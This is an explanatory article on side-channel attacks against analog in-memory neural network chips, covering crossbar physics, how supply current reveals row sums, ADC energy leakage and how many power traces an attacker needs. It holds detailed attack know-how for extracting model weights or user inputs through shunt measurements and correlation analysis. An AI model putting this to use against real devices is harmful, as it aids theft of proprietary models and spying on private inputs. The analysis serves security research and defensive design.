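# Side-channel attacks on analog neural networks through power, electromagnetic and acoustic emissions

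## How analog neural networks compute and how side channels are measured

An analog neural network chip does most of a neural network's arithmetic with electric currents or charges instead of binary logic. It does this arithmetic inside the memory that holds the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so the method is called analog in-memory computing. The method is attractive because it saves energy, whereas a conventional processor has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly. *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* (Sapui, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states that fetching one number from off-chip memory takes 100 to 500 times as much energy as the calculation that uses it.

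While any chip computes, its supply current rises and falls, the electromagnetic field around it changes, and components on the circuit board may hum. A side channel is a physical by-product of this kind from which someone can infer secret data. Leakage is the part of the measured signal that depends on the secret. It is different from leakage current, the small current that passes through a transistor in its off state. Side-channel analysis comes from the study of encryption, where the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in the late 1990s that a device's power consumption can reveal the secret key it is using. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) surveys how researchers have since applied the same methods to neural networks, mostly on digital chips.

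Work on analog chips began later. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022), Wang, Meng and colleagues simulated an attack that extracted a network from an analog in-memory accelerator. They knew of no earlier attack that had done this.

### From a network layer to a crossbar

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs: multiply every input by its own weight and add the products. A non-linear rule, the activation function, then acts on the total. One common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. With the inputs as a vector $x$ and the weights as a matrix $W$, all the sums of a layer form a single matrix-vector product:

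$$y_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\, x_i$$

Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, also use matrix-vector products. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image, and the chip computes one product at each position. A kernel of 3 by 3 weights over an image with three colour channels becomes a column of 27 weights. A fully connected layer needs only one matrix-vector product per image, while a convolutional layer needs one for every kernel position and therefore uses the hardware for longer.

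Products of this kind make up 95 to 99 per cent of the operations a trained network performs, according to Peddie (2026) in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*.

A crossbar computes the product with a grid of memory cells. Each input has a row wire, each output has a column wire, and a cell joins the two wires at every crossing. The cell's conductance, a measure of how easily it passes current, stores the weight. By Ohm's law, a cell of conductance $G$ under a voltage $V$ passes a current $GV$, which is the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into one column wire add up, which is the sum:

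$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij}\, V_i$$

An example crossbar has two rows and three columns. The conductances of the cells in row 1 are 10, 40 and 50 microsiemens, and those in row 2 are all 20 microsiemens. The inputs are 0.2 V and 0.1 V.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 at 0.2 V | 10 µS passes 2 µA | 40 µS passes 8 µA | 50 µS passes 10 µA |
| Row 2 at 0.1 V | 20 µS passes 2 µA | 20 µS passes 2 µA | 20 µS passes 2 µA |
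| Column current | 4 µA | 10 µA | 12 µA |

A digital processor would need six multiplications and three additions to compute this result. The crossbar computes it in one step, and would still need one step with a hundred rows.

A conductance cannot be negative, so designers put positive and negative weights in separate columns of the crossbar and subtract one current from the other. Resistive cells also have limited precision. Wang and colleagues assume cells with 16 distinguishable levels between 1 and 100 microsiemens, or four bits, and split each eight-bit weight across two cells. The weight 181, for instance, equals 11 × 16 + 5, so one cell holds 11 and the other holds 5. Digital logic later multiplies the first column's result by 16 and adds the second column's result. Because positive and negative weights each need two columns, every output of the layer takes four. Wire resistance and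 differences between cells typically limit a crossbar to about 128 rows and 128 columns, so a large weight matrix has to be split across many crossbars.

### One input through a tile

A tile consists of a crossbar and its drivers, converters and local digital logic. Commercial tiles can contain much more. According to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Launches industry-first AI analog matrix processor*, the M1108, an early chip from the American company Mythic, had 108 tiles, each with an array of flash memory cells, analog-to-digital converters (ADCs), a small 32-bit processor, a vector unit, conventional memory and a network router.

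The tile that Wang and colleagues modelled in software is simpler. It uses bit-serial input, in which drivers feed an eight-bit number to the array one bit at a time, and each row receives either a fixed voltage pulse or nothing. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) instead describes an arrangement with a digital-to-analog converter on each row, which turns the number into a proportional voltage.

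Applying the inputs one bit at a time gives the same answer in the worked example. Let 0.2 V and 0.1 V stand for the inputs 2 and 1, which are 10 and 01 in binary, and let the fixed voltage be 0.1 V. If the higher bit goes first, the first step drives only row 1, and the columns carry 1, 4 and 5 microamperes. The second step drives only row 2, and each column carries 2 microamperes. Results from the higher bit count double, so the totals are 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and 2 × 5 + 2 = 12.

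A 50 MHz clock drives the inputs of the modelled tile, so each bit takes one 20-nanosecond step and the full number takes eight of these steps. In each step, the drivers switch on a transistor beside each cell, and the currents collect on the column wires. A small circuit subtracts the negative weights' current from the positive weights' current. The difference charges or discharges a capacitor that starts at half the supply voltage. The capacitor then holds the analog result until an ADC converts it to a number.

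ADCs take up a lot of chip area and use a lot of energy, so several columns usually share one, which converts their results in turn. The type that Wang and colleagues modelled uses binary search. In each of eight cycles, it compares the held voltage with the midpoint of the remaining range and keeps the half that contains the voltage, which determines one bit of the result.

The remaining steps are digital. Shifters scale each result by the place value of its input bit and memory cell, as in the examples above, and adders accumulate the sum. After all eight input bits have gone through, the chip applies the activation function, merges neighbouring outputs if the network requires it, and sends the results to the tiles that hold the next layer.

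An analog chip is only partly analog. In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says the company's analog hardware only multiplies matrices, which covers 95 per cent of the problem, and digital circuits handle the other 5 per cent. The digital and supporting circuits can use a much larger share of the energy. Peddie calculates that the EN100, a chip from the American company EnCharge AI, delivers about 24 trillion operations per second per watt, while EnCharge's chief executive cites 150 trillion for matrix multiplication alone in published chips. If both figures held for one chip, matrix multiplication would use about a sixth of the power, and data movement, memory and control would use the rest. Measurements at the supply pins record the combined power of all these parts.

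### Resistive and charge-domain arrays

In the crossbar described so far, current flows through a resistance for as long as the row voltage is on. Several kinds of memory cell can serve as that resistance. A resistive memory (RRAM) cell is a thin insulator between two metal layers, and a voltage pulse forms or breaks a conducting filament in it. Because the filament forms partly at random, two cells programmed the same way differ somewhat. A single cell's current can also flicker between levels while the chip reads it. Magnetic memory stores a bit in two magnetic layers, which conduct better when magnetised in the same direction than in opposite directions. *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications* (2025) lists several more candidates, including flash and phase-change memory.

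A charge-domain array adds its results as charge on capacitors. In the common form, the weights sit in SRAM, the fast digital memory used in processors. Each cell has a fixed capacitor beside it, which charges only if the stored bit and the input bit are both 1. Suppose a column's four cells store 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the input bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Two of the four capacitors charge, say to 0.8 V. The circuit then connects all four, the charge spreads evenly, and the column settles at 0.4 V, which the ADC reads as a count of two. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), a paper on software for simulating such chips, also describes a variant in which the capacitance itself is programmable and stores the weight.

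EnCharge's EN100 is a charge-domain design. Its capacitors are made from the chip's metal wiring, according to Flaherty in *PCIe cards tap analog in-memory compute for low power AI inference*. Peddie notes that the approach avoids continuous current flow. Charge moves in short bursts as the capacitors fill, so the supply current has a different waveform from that of a resistive array, and an attack developed on RRAM may not work on the EN100.

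Designs also differ in when they convert analog results to digital. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an SRAM array of 256 by 128 cells that adds binary-weighted partial results as charge before the ADC reads them. Compared with converting first and adding digitally, this raised throughput 6.6 times and energy efficiency 1.5 times. It also requires fewer conversions, so an attacker who expects a conversion after every input bit may not find that pattern.

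### Measuring power, fields and sound

Researchers have studied power more than any other side channel. It accounted for 36.5 per cent of the side-channel attacks published between 2015 and 2020, according to a count that Sanjaya and colleagues cite. To measure power, the attacker puts a small resistor of known value, called a shunt, into the supply line and connects an oscilloscope across it. By Ohm's law, the voltage across the shunt is proportional to the supply current, and current times supply voltage gives power. A computer sends inputs to the chip and stores the recordings. A recording of current or power during a computation is called a power trace.

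The signals are small. If the two-row crossbar in the worked example were the only load on its supply, its 26 microamperes would produce 26 microvolts across a one-ohm shunt, which is below the noise of an ordinary oscilloscope. A whole chip draws far more current, but the other currents mask the one of interest, and capacitors on the chip and board smooth out fast changes before they reach the shunt. Attackers therefore average many traces of the same computation. Averaging N traces reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so a hundred traces bring it down to a tenth. Sapui points out that analog in-memory chips are well suited to this method because the weights stay unchanged in the same cells from one query to the next.

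An attacker can sometimes measure a power side channel without an oscilloscope. On reconfigurable chips used by several customers at once, one customer's circuit can include a timing sensor that responds to dips in the shared supply voltage. Some processors also report their energy use to software, as Intel's do through an interface called RAPL. Researchers have used both methods against digital hardware.

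An attacker measures electromagnetic emissions with a near-field probe, typically a coil a few millimetres across or smaller, held just above the chip. A changing current in the chip's wires produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil that an oscilloscope records. The attacker doesn't have to cut into the supply line. A small coil also responds mainly to the currents beneath it, so in principle it can isolate one region of a chip, while a shunt measures only the total current.

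Acoustic emissions are measured with a microphone. They come mostly from the power supply circuitry, where coils and ceramic capacitors vibrate slightly as the load changes, and hardly at all from the transistors. An ordinary microphone is limited mainly by its speed, since it responds only up to about 20 kHz. One cycle at that frequency lasts 50 microseconds, as long as 2,500 of the 20-nanosecond input steps in Wang and colleagues' tile. A microphone might therefore detect when a computation starts and how long its larger phases last, but it could not resolve single steps.

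### From traces to secrets

Sometimes one look at a trace is enough, for instance when two operations draw visibly different amounts of power. Weaker leakage calls for statistics.

Correlation power analysis (CPA) finds a secret value by testing guesses against power measurements. The attacker runs the chip on many known inputs and records a power trace for each. For every candidate value of the secret, such as each of the 16 levels a memory cell can hold, a power model predicts how much power the chip should have drawn on each input. The attacker keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. On digital chips, the model is often the number of ones in a stored value, or the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another. Sapui argues that such counts do not describe an analog array, where the current varies continuously with inputs and conductances.

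Correlation also ignores scale, which matters more here than in cryptography. If a trace depended on one cell alone, guesses of 10 and 20 microsiemens would predict currents of the same shape, one twice the size of the other, and CPA could not distinguish them. The attacker therefore needs a prediction whose shape changes with the guess, such as the number of ones in an ADC's output.

How many traces a CPA needs depends on the strength of the correlation, ρ. Sapui uses the estimate

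$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{\rho^2}$$

where z sets the confidence the attacker wants. With z = 4, a correlation of 0.1 calls for about 1,600 traces and a correlation of 0.01 for about 160,000.

In a profiled attack, the attackers first use a device similar to the victim's, with inputs and secrets they control, to record how the signal looks for each known value. They summarise the recordings as statistical templates or train a neural network on them, then apply the result to traces from the victim. This usually takes far fewer victim traces than CPA. However, analog cells differ from one to the next, so a profile from one chip may fit another poorly. This problem does not arise in simulations that profile and attack the same modelled chip.

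The leakage test, known as TVLA (test vector leakage assessment), recovers nothing. It asks whether two sets of traces differ, most often one set with a fixed input and one with random inputs. At each point in time the tester computes Welch's t,

$$t = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

from the means, variances and sizes of the two sets. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of leakage. The outcome depends heavily on how long one measures. Suppose the two means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 traces in each set, t is about 2.2 and the chip passes; with 5,000 in each, t is 5 and the same chip fails. A pass thus means little without the number of traces, and a fail does not tell anyone how hard it would be to extract a weight or an image.

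### What attackers want and how close they get

A neural network chip holds up to three secrets: the network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights, and the input it is processing. The architecture and weights belong to the developer, and the likely thief is a competitor. With the architecture alone, a competitor can copy the design without repeating the research behind it. Wang and colleagues mention that an attacker can also use the architecture to prepare adversarial attacks, which are inputs with small changes that make the network err. The weights are more valuable, because together with the architecture they make up the finished product. Chip makers can block the ordinary ways of reading out the weights, so an attacker would turn to a side channel.

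An attacker may want the user's input, such as a door camera picture or a medical scan, to spy on someone. Inputs are in one respect harder to recover than weights, because someone who buys a device to copy its weights can repeat a measurement thousands of times, while a private picture may pass through the chip once and leave a single trace.

Researchers often label attackers by colour, but they do not agree on what the colours mean. For Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, a white-box attacker knows the system completely, down to its source code. In a scale that Sanjaya and colleagues reproduce, which runs from "red box" to "golden box", a white-box attacker is one who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Sapui uses the term for someone with the chip on a laboratory bench. It is safer to describe the access itself,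 here from least to most:

- The attacker can measure at the supply pins and nothing more, as someone might who has tampered with a power adapter. The inputs and the results stay out of sight.
- The attacker also sees the outputs, and perhaps can have the same unknown input run again.
- The attacker chooses the inputs. Any buyer of a device with an open interface can do this, and can also pause between inputs.
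- The attacker has, in addition, a second device of the same type whose weights and inputs are known, and can build a profile on it.
- The attacker has opened the package and can probe parts of the chip separately, with control of the inputs as well.

Customers of a shared chip do not fit this ranking because they have no physical access, yet their own circuits may sense the power supply they share with other users.

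Simulated attacks tend to assume that the attacker has extensive knowledge of the hardware and extensive access to it. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the size of the crossbars and the type and number of the ADCs, controls inputs and outputs, and can delay each input until the previous one has finished. Their simulated attacker also records a separate trace for every tile, though not for single cells. They say that carefully designed invasive attacks could make this possible. On a chip like the M1108, an attacker limited to shared supply pins would record the combined signal of 108 tiles.

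### Analog chips on the market in 2026

Few people outside the companies that make analog neural network chips have one to measure. Mythic comes closest to selling them openly. Its home page, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, offers evaluation kits on request, advertises the M1 chip for cameras and drones, and calls the technology "operational, proven, and available today". The M1 stores its weights in flash memory. Its successor, Vanguard, is due in 2027 and will pair an analog die of 30 million cells and 4,096 ADCs with a separate digital die, according to Mythic's *ANALOG ERA, sCALED UP*.

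For its next generation, Mythic has licensed a flash cell that stores up to eight bits and has a read current of only a few nanoamperes, according to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology for its Next Generation* (March 2026). This current is about a thousandth of the cell currents in the worked example above. Attacks modelled on RRAM with conductances of up to 100 microsiemens rely on a much stronger signal per cell than this flash cell would give.

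EnCharge announced the EN100 in May 2025 and has since opened two rounds of early access. As of November 2026 it had not published a price, shipment figures or a date for general sale, and Peddie treats the product as not yet in volume production. TetraMem, whose chips use RRAM, is at an earlier stage. In *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, Peddie (2026) reported in October that the company's MLX200 had passed validation in silicon and that it had sent the newer MLX300 design for manufacture.

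The most useful news for outside researchers may be a smaller product from the memory company Weebit Nano, which in November 2026 opened its RRAM silicon to researchers who study in-memory computing (Harold, 2026, *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI*). *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) reports that the company was showing a board with a reconfigurable chip and sample code that month. Weebit Nano intends the board for work on AI designs, but a security laboratory could also put a shunt in its supply line to measure the current it draws.

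## What circuit theory says the supply current reveals

A shunt in the supply line measures only the total current a chip draws, so anything an attacker learns about the weights must come from their effect on this total. In a resistive crossbar, this effect follows from Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws.

### The total current of a resistive crossbar

Assume that every column wire stays at zero volts during the computation, because an amplifier at its end holds it there. Each cell then has its row's full voltage across it and passes a current $G_{ij}V_i$. The cells of a row share one voltage, so their conductances simply add:

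$$I_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \sum_j G_{ij} V_i = \sum_i V_i R_i, \qquad R_i = \sum_j G_{ij}$$

$R_i$ is the row sum, the total conductance of all cells on row $i$. In the worked example, the row sums are 100 and 60 microsiemens and the inputs are 0.2 V and 0.1 V. The total current is 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 microamperes, which equals the sum of the column currents of 4, 10 and 12 microamperes.

If the conductances in row 1 change from 10, 40 and 50 to 30, 30 and 40, the columns carry 8, 8 and 10 microamperes, but the total is still 26. Other input voltages cannot distinguish the two sets of conductances, because each voltage multiplies the same row sum. The array current alone therefore reveals only row sums, not individual weights. A crossbar of 128 by 128 cells has 16,384 conductances but only 128 row sums.

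Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks with Power Consumption*, derives the same formula and notes that driving one row at a time gives each row sum directly. Merkel also simulated one-layer networks and compared the row sums with the network's sensitivity to each input, meaning how much a small change in that input changes the network's error. Averaged over the test images, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.98 for handwritten digits and 0.87 to 0.91 for small photographs. For individual images it was only 0.26 to 0.70. Row sums can help an attacker choose which pixels to tamper with, but there are far too few of them to copy the network.

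The power that the cells turn into heat is

$$P = \sum_i V_i^2 R_i$$

or 0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 60 = 4.6 microwatts in the example. Two papers on energy use, Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *Power-MSE trade-off of Factorized Low-rank Approximated Computation Scheme with Memristors*, and *Modeling Memristor-Based Neural Networks with Manhattan Update* (2025), also add up squared voltage times conductance over all cells. With bit-serial input, every active row has the same voltage, so current and power rise and fall together.

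Sapui instead writes the power as $\mathbf{v}^\top G\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ lists the input voltages. This product is undefined for a crossbar with two rows and three columns, and it is generally wrong for a square one. Without its third column, the example array would dissipate 2.4 microwatts, but Sapui's expression gives 1.8. The expression multiplies the voltages of different rows, although no cell connects two rows. If such cross terms existed, an attacker could drive two rows together and learn about individual pairs of cells, so the expression overstates the leakage. Sapui also understates the leakage in another way, by counting only deviations from the ideal conductances, when even perfect cells would reveal their row sums.

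An attacker who wants the input can use the same formula. With the weights fixed, the total current is the sum of the inputs, each weighted by its row sum. If the inputs arrive bit by bit, the attacker weights each step by its place value. The example array draws 10 microamperes in the step for the higher bits and 6 in the step for the lower bits, and 2 × 10 + 6 is again 26. *PowerGAN* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines simulated power in this way. A single total cannot determine the nine pixels under a 3 by 3 kernel, although the paper calls the relation between input and power one-to-one, so the attacker needs totals from many overlapping kernel positions. Together, these totals form a blurred copy of the picture, and the row sums determine the blur.

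### How the coding of signed weights changes the row sum

Designers can represent negative weights in several ways, and the choice determines what a row sum means. The table shows a row with the weights 3, −1 and 0, at 10 microsiemens per unit of weight.

| Coding | Cell conductances (µS) | Row sum (µS) | What the row sum reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell per weight, with an offset of 50 µS | 80, 40, 50 | 170 | The sum of the weights with their signs, 2 |
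| A pair of cells, one of them always at the minimum of 1 µS | 31 and 1, 1 and 11, 1 and 1 | 46 | The sum of the absolute weights, 4 |
| A pair of cells that always add up to 100 µS | 65 and 35, 45 and 55, 50 and 50 | 300 | Nothing about the weights |

When the coding keeps one cell of each pair at minimum conductance, the attacker subtracts the known contribution of the minimum conductances, here 6 microsiemens, and divides the remaining 40 by 10. The signs are lost because a cell draws the same current on either side of the pair, and the chip subtracts the negative current from the positive only after the supply has delivered both. Lu and colleagues derive the general form of this result. In their design, each column has its own scale factor, so the row sum gives a weighted total of the absolute weights.

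If each pair adds up to a constant, the total current is the same for every set of weights, but it still depends on the input. With bit-serial input, it is proportional to the number of rows that receive a 1.

This protection increases energy use. Trained networks have many weights near zero, and a zero weight takes 100 microsiemens of conductance in the constant-sum coding but only 2 in the coding with a cell at the minimum. In *A Calibratable Model for Fast Energy Estimation of MVM Operations on RRAM*, Cubero-Cascante, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found in simulation that the minimum coding used less energy than the single-cell offset coding in every image-recognition network they ran. A designer trying to save energy will therefore tend to choose a coding that reveals absolute weights.

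The constant sum also protects the weights only if the attacker measures both halves of each pair together. Lu and colleagues place the positive and negative cells in separate crossbars. If a chip did this with the constant-sum coding, an attacker who probed only the positive crossbar would measure 65 + 45 + 50 = 160 microsiemens in the example and could work out the signed sum of the weights from that total.

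Splitting a weight across several cells makes the row sum harder to interpret. In the tile that Wang and colleagues modelled in 2022, the weight 181 (11 × 16 + 5) is stored in one cell at level 11 and another at level 5. The weight 91 (5 × 16 + 11) uses the same two levels in the opposite order. The supply delivers the same current for both weights because the chip applies the factor of 16 only after digitising the results.

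### Circuits that respond to single columns

The row-sum formula covers only the cells. Any circuit that handles one column at a time adds information about how the conductance is spread across the columns, unless its power is proportional to the column's current.

For example, each amplifier that holds a column at zero volts sends that column's current $I_j$ through a feedback resistor $r$, which dissipates $r I_j^2$. With the original row 1, the squared column currents add up to 16 + 100 + 144 = 260. With the altered row, they add up to 64 + 64 + 100 = 228. If each resistor is 10 kilohms, together they would dissipate 2.6 microwatts in the first case and 2.3 in the second, although the array current is identical. An attacker still could not tell which column is which, because swapping two columns leaves the sum unchanged.

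Not every design holds its columns at zero. Sapui models columns that charge up like capacitors during the computation. In that model, the energy of a column with active conductance $G$ after a time $t$ is proportional to

$$\left(1 - e^{-tG/C}\right)^2$$

where $C$ is the capacitance of the column wire. The curve flattens as the column fills, so ten extra microsiemens add less energy to a strongly conducting column than to one partway up the curve. With both rows of the example switched on and $C/t$ set to 50 microsiemens, the two versions of row 1 give total energies about 2 per cent apart. The ambiguity of the row sum is thus weaker in such a design, though the attacker has to detect a small difference.

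Wire resistance has a similar but smaller effect. Voltage drops along the wire, so cells far from the driver receive slightly less than the nominal input. If each segment of the row wire had 2.2 ohms of resistance, the two versions of row 1 would differ by about 2 nanoamperes out of 20 microamperes. In a large array, wire resistance mainly reduces the signal. Cubero-Cascante and colleagues simulated a 64 by 64 crossbar. With no wire resistance, the energy of a cell ranged from about 5 to 52 femtojoules, depending on its conductance. With realistic wires, the range narrowed to about 8 to 20 femtojoules. Their corrected energy formula agreed with detailed circuit simulations to within 1 per cent. It also includes a term for switching on the transistors beside the cells, which depends on the input and not on the weights.

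### Why the energy of a converter depends on its output

The ADC processes column results separately, and the energy it uses depends on the number it produces. A successive-approximation converter, which finds that number by binary search, generates its trial voltages with a bank of capacitors, each half the size of the one before it. To test a bit, the converter connects that bit's capacitor to a reference voltage. If the bit is 0, the converter returns the capacitor to ground, which wastes the charge the capacitor took.

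Wang and colleagues calculate the energy of each test from the charge that flows out of the reference supply. Their equation can be written as

$$E_n = V_{\text{ref}}\left[C_n\,(V_{\text{ref}} - \Delta V) - \Delta V \sum_{i<n} C_i D_i\right]$$

Here $C_n$ is the capacitor under test, $D_i$ is the value already found for bit $i$, and $\Delta V$ is the voltage change on the wire that joins all the capacitors.

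In a two-bit converter with capacitors $2C$ and $C$, and another fixed $C$ completing the bank, the first test draws $CV_{\text{ref}}^2$ of energy whatever the result. If the first bit is 1, the second test raises the common voltage by a quarter of $V_{\text{ref}}$ and draws $0.25\,CV_{\text{ref}}^2$. If the first bit is 0, the large capacitor returns to ground, the common voltage falls by the same amount, and the second test draws $1.25\,CV_{\text{ref}}^2$. The second test uses five times as much energy after a 0 as after a 1.

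The same calculation for three bits gives totals of 5.6, 5.1, 4.1 and 2.6 units for the outputs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. The outputs in each pair differ only in the last bit, which uses no energy because no test follows it. Consistent with this, *S2ADC* reports decoding the supply current of an unprotected 12-bit converter with more than 99 per cent accuracy for every bit except the lowest. Some converters switch their capacitors in a different order to save energy, which changes the relation between output and energy, so an attacker must know or learn the relation for the specific converter.

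An oscillator-based converter works differently. The column's voltage $V$ sets the frequency of an oscillator, and a digital counter counts the cycles in a fixed time. Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025), in *TraceFormer*, give the frequency as

$$f = f_0 + kV$$

where $f_0$ is the frequency at zero input and $k$ is the increase per volt. Suppose $f_0$ is 100 MHz and $k$ is 500 MHz per volt. An input of 0.1 V gives 150 MHz and an input of 0.2 V gives 200 MHz, so in 100 nanoseconds the counter registers 15 or 20 cycles. Each cycle charges and discharges roughly the same capacitance, and the average power rises in proportion to the frequency. The spacing of the current pulses gives the attacker the same information again.

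Flash converters, which compare the input with all their thresholds at once, also leak information about their input. Chen and Savidis describe an attack that uses the monotonic relation between such a converter's power and its input.

*LSB-Reused Protection Technique in Secure SAR ADC against Power Side-Channel Attack* concludes from a mathematical analysis that the analog supply pin of a successive-approximation converter reveals more than its digital supply or reference pin. According to Siyadatzadeh and colleagues, modern chips that mix analog and digital circuits typically give the analog parts their own supply line. Designers do this to keep digital noise out of the analog circuits, but this also keeps it out of an attacker's measurement.

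The array and the converter also draw current at different times. In the traces Wang and colleagues simulated in 2022, each input bit produces a surge from the array, then a few quiet nanoseconds, then dense activity from the converter and digital logic. An attacker can therefore look for row sums in one part of the trace and column results in another. Separating individual columns is harder. The tile in *PowerGAN* has 128 columns and four converters, which work at the same time and need 32 rounds to read every column. Wang and colleagues judged it impractical to distinguish those rounds in a noisy trace, so they used the rounds' total energy.

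If the attacker can separate the conversions and drive one row at a time, each column result depends on a single cell, so the summation in the array no longer hides the weights.

### What drives the current in a charge-domain array

In the earlier charge-domain example, two of a column's four capacitors charged to 0.8 V. If each capacitor is one femtofarad, those two draw 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 femtocoulombs from the supply. Sharing this charge among all four capacitors afterwards draws no more charge from the supply.

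For a whole array whose capacitors all start empty, the total charge is

$$Q = CV \sum_i x_i\, n_i$$

where $x_i$ is the input bit of row $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of ones stored on that row. The formula has the same structure as the one for the resistive crossbar, with a count of stored ones in place of the row sum. An attacker again learns one number per row. The current flows only while the capacitors fill, so a longer computation step does not give a larger signal.

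The result changes if the circuit does not empty the capacitors between steps. After the first step of the example, all four hold 0.4 V. Raising one of them to 0.8 V in the next step takes half as much charge as it would if the capacitor were empty, so the supply current depends on the previous result as well as the present one.

Other designs permanently connect all the capacitors in a column on one side and drive the other sides separately. If the circuit drives $k$ of $N$ capacitors, the shared side rises to $kV/N$, and the supply delivers a charge of $k(1 - k/N)CV$. With four capacitors, driving one, two, three or four takes a charge of $0.75CV$, $CV$, $0.75CV$ or 0, respectively. Column results of 1 and 3 therefore take the same charge. However, because the charge is no longer proportional to the column result, the total over several columns depends on how the stored 1s are distributed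 among them. The supply current of a charge-domain chip thus depends on circuit details that manufacturers may not publish.

### The supply network as a filter

Wires, inductances and capacitors lie between the array and the attacker's shunt. Sapui describes the measured current as

$$I_{\text{supply}}(t) = \big[(I_{\text{array}} + I_{\text{other}}) * h\big](t) + n(t)$$

where $I_{\text{other}}$ is the current of the converters, drivers and other circuits, $n$ is noise, and $h$ is the response of the supply network to a short pulse. The asterisk stands for convolution, which here means that each short burst of current reaches the shunt as a longer, smoother one.

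In Sapui's simulations, a 0.8 V source powers the chip through a circuit board and package. The network's inductances include one of 150 picohenries, and the die has 320 nanofarads of capacitance. Together, these two components would resonate at $1/(2\pi\sqrt{LC})$, or about 23 MHz, and weaken faster signals. A filter made of them alone would pass about a quarter of a 50 MHz signal to the shunt, but only about 0.2 per cent of a 500 MHz signal. Wang and colleagues drive their array inputs at 50 MHz and their digital logic at 500 MHz, so an attacker outside the package could see a weakened version of the array steps but would probably miss individual logic cycles. The converter in *S2ADC* made 1.25 million conversions per second, so each of its tests lasted tens of nanoseconds and was much easier to resolve.

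The filter spreads charge out in time without removing it. If the attacker waits long enough between computations, the total charge of each one still reaches the shunt. The filter also distorts every trace in the same way, so an attacker using a profiled attack can learn the distortion along with the signal.

On a chip shared by several customers, the power supply network carries the side-channel signal from one customer to another. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) explains that in digital logic, each signal change charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the current this draws briefly lowers the shared supply voltage. Current drawn by an analog array would lower the voltage in the same way, but it can flow without any switching.

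### Noise, averaging and the number of traces

Small signals need many traces because averaging $N$ traces reduces random noise only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the noise in each trace is one millivolt, averaging about 1,500 traces reduces it to 26 microvolts, the size of the signal across a one-ohm shunt in the worked example. The 16 levels of Wang and colleagues' cells are 6.6 microsiemens apart, so at 0.2 V a one-level change in a single cell changes the shunt voltage by only 1.3 microvolts. Reducing the noise to that size takes about 570,000 traces.

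Averaging traces reduces noise that changes from one trace to the next, such as thermal noise in the circuits and noise from the oscilloscope. It does not remove programming errors, because the chip sets each cell once and the error stays. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one microsiemens, the sum of a 256-cell row is typically off by √256 = 16 microsiemens, or more than two levels. Averaging more traces gives the attacker a more precise sum of the actual conductances, but this still differs from the intended sum. Slow flicker in a cell's current averages out only if the measurements continue for much longer than each flicker lasts.

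The estimate $N \approx z^2/\rho^2$, introduced earlier for CPA, follows from the same square root. If a prediction has nothing to do with the traces, its measured correlation still varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A true correlation $\rho$ stands out by $z$ standard deviations once $\rho\sqrt{N}$ reaches $z$. For a correlation of 0.05 and a $z$ of 4.5,

$$N \approx \frac{4.5^2}{0.05^2} = \frac{20.25}{0.0025} = 8{,}100$$

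A correlation of 0.05 means the prediction explains only 0.25 per cent of the variation in the traces. Such low values are likely in a crossbar even without noise. If 128 rows with equal row sums receive independent random inputs, each row accounts for 1/128 of the variation, and detecting one row takes about 2,600 traces. If 108 such tiles ran at once on a single supply pin, the number would rise to about 280,000. An attacker who knows all the inputs can use fewer traces by fitting all the row sums together, because the other rows then no longer count as noise.

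The estimate of 8,100 traces is only for distinguishing a correct guess from one unrelated to the measurements. Distinguishing it from a similar wrong guess takes about $2/(1-r)$ times as many traces, where $r$ is the correlation between the two guesses' predictions. With $r = 0.98$, that is 810,000 traces. Neighbouring weight values often give similar predictions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) simulated attacks on digital networks and did not recover every weight exactly, even with 150,000 idealised traces.

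### Whether theory makes analog chips special

Sapui argues that analog arrays are especially exposed to power analysis, partly because their weights stay fixed, which lets an attacker average repeated measurements. Their current also flows throughout the computation, whereas digital circuits leak in short bursts when bits change.

Averaging repeated traces also works on a digital accelerator with fixed weights, because it performs the same operations on the same numbers each time it receives the same input. Averaging is therefore a weaker argument than it seems for analog arrays being easier to attack. A digital chip that processes its weights one after another may even be easier to attack in one respect, because each weight has its own moment in the trace, while an analog array uses thousands of weights at once. The analog signal does differ in being continuous, but the extra detail helps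 an attacker only if the noise is smaller than the gap between neighbouring conductance levels.

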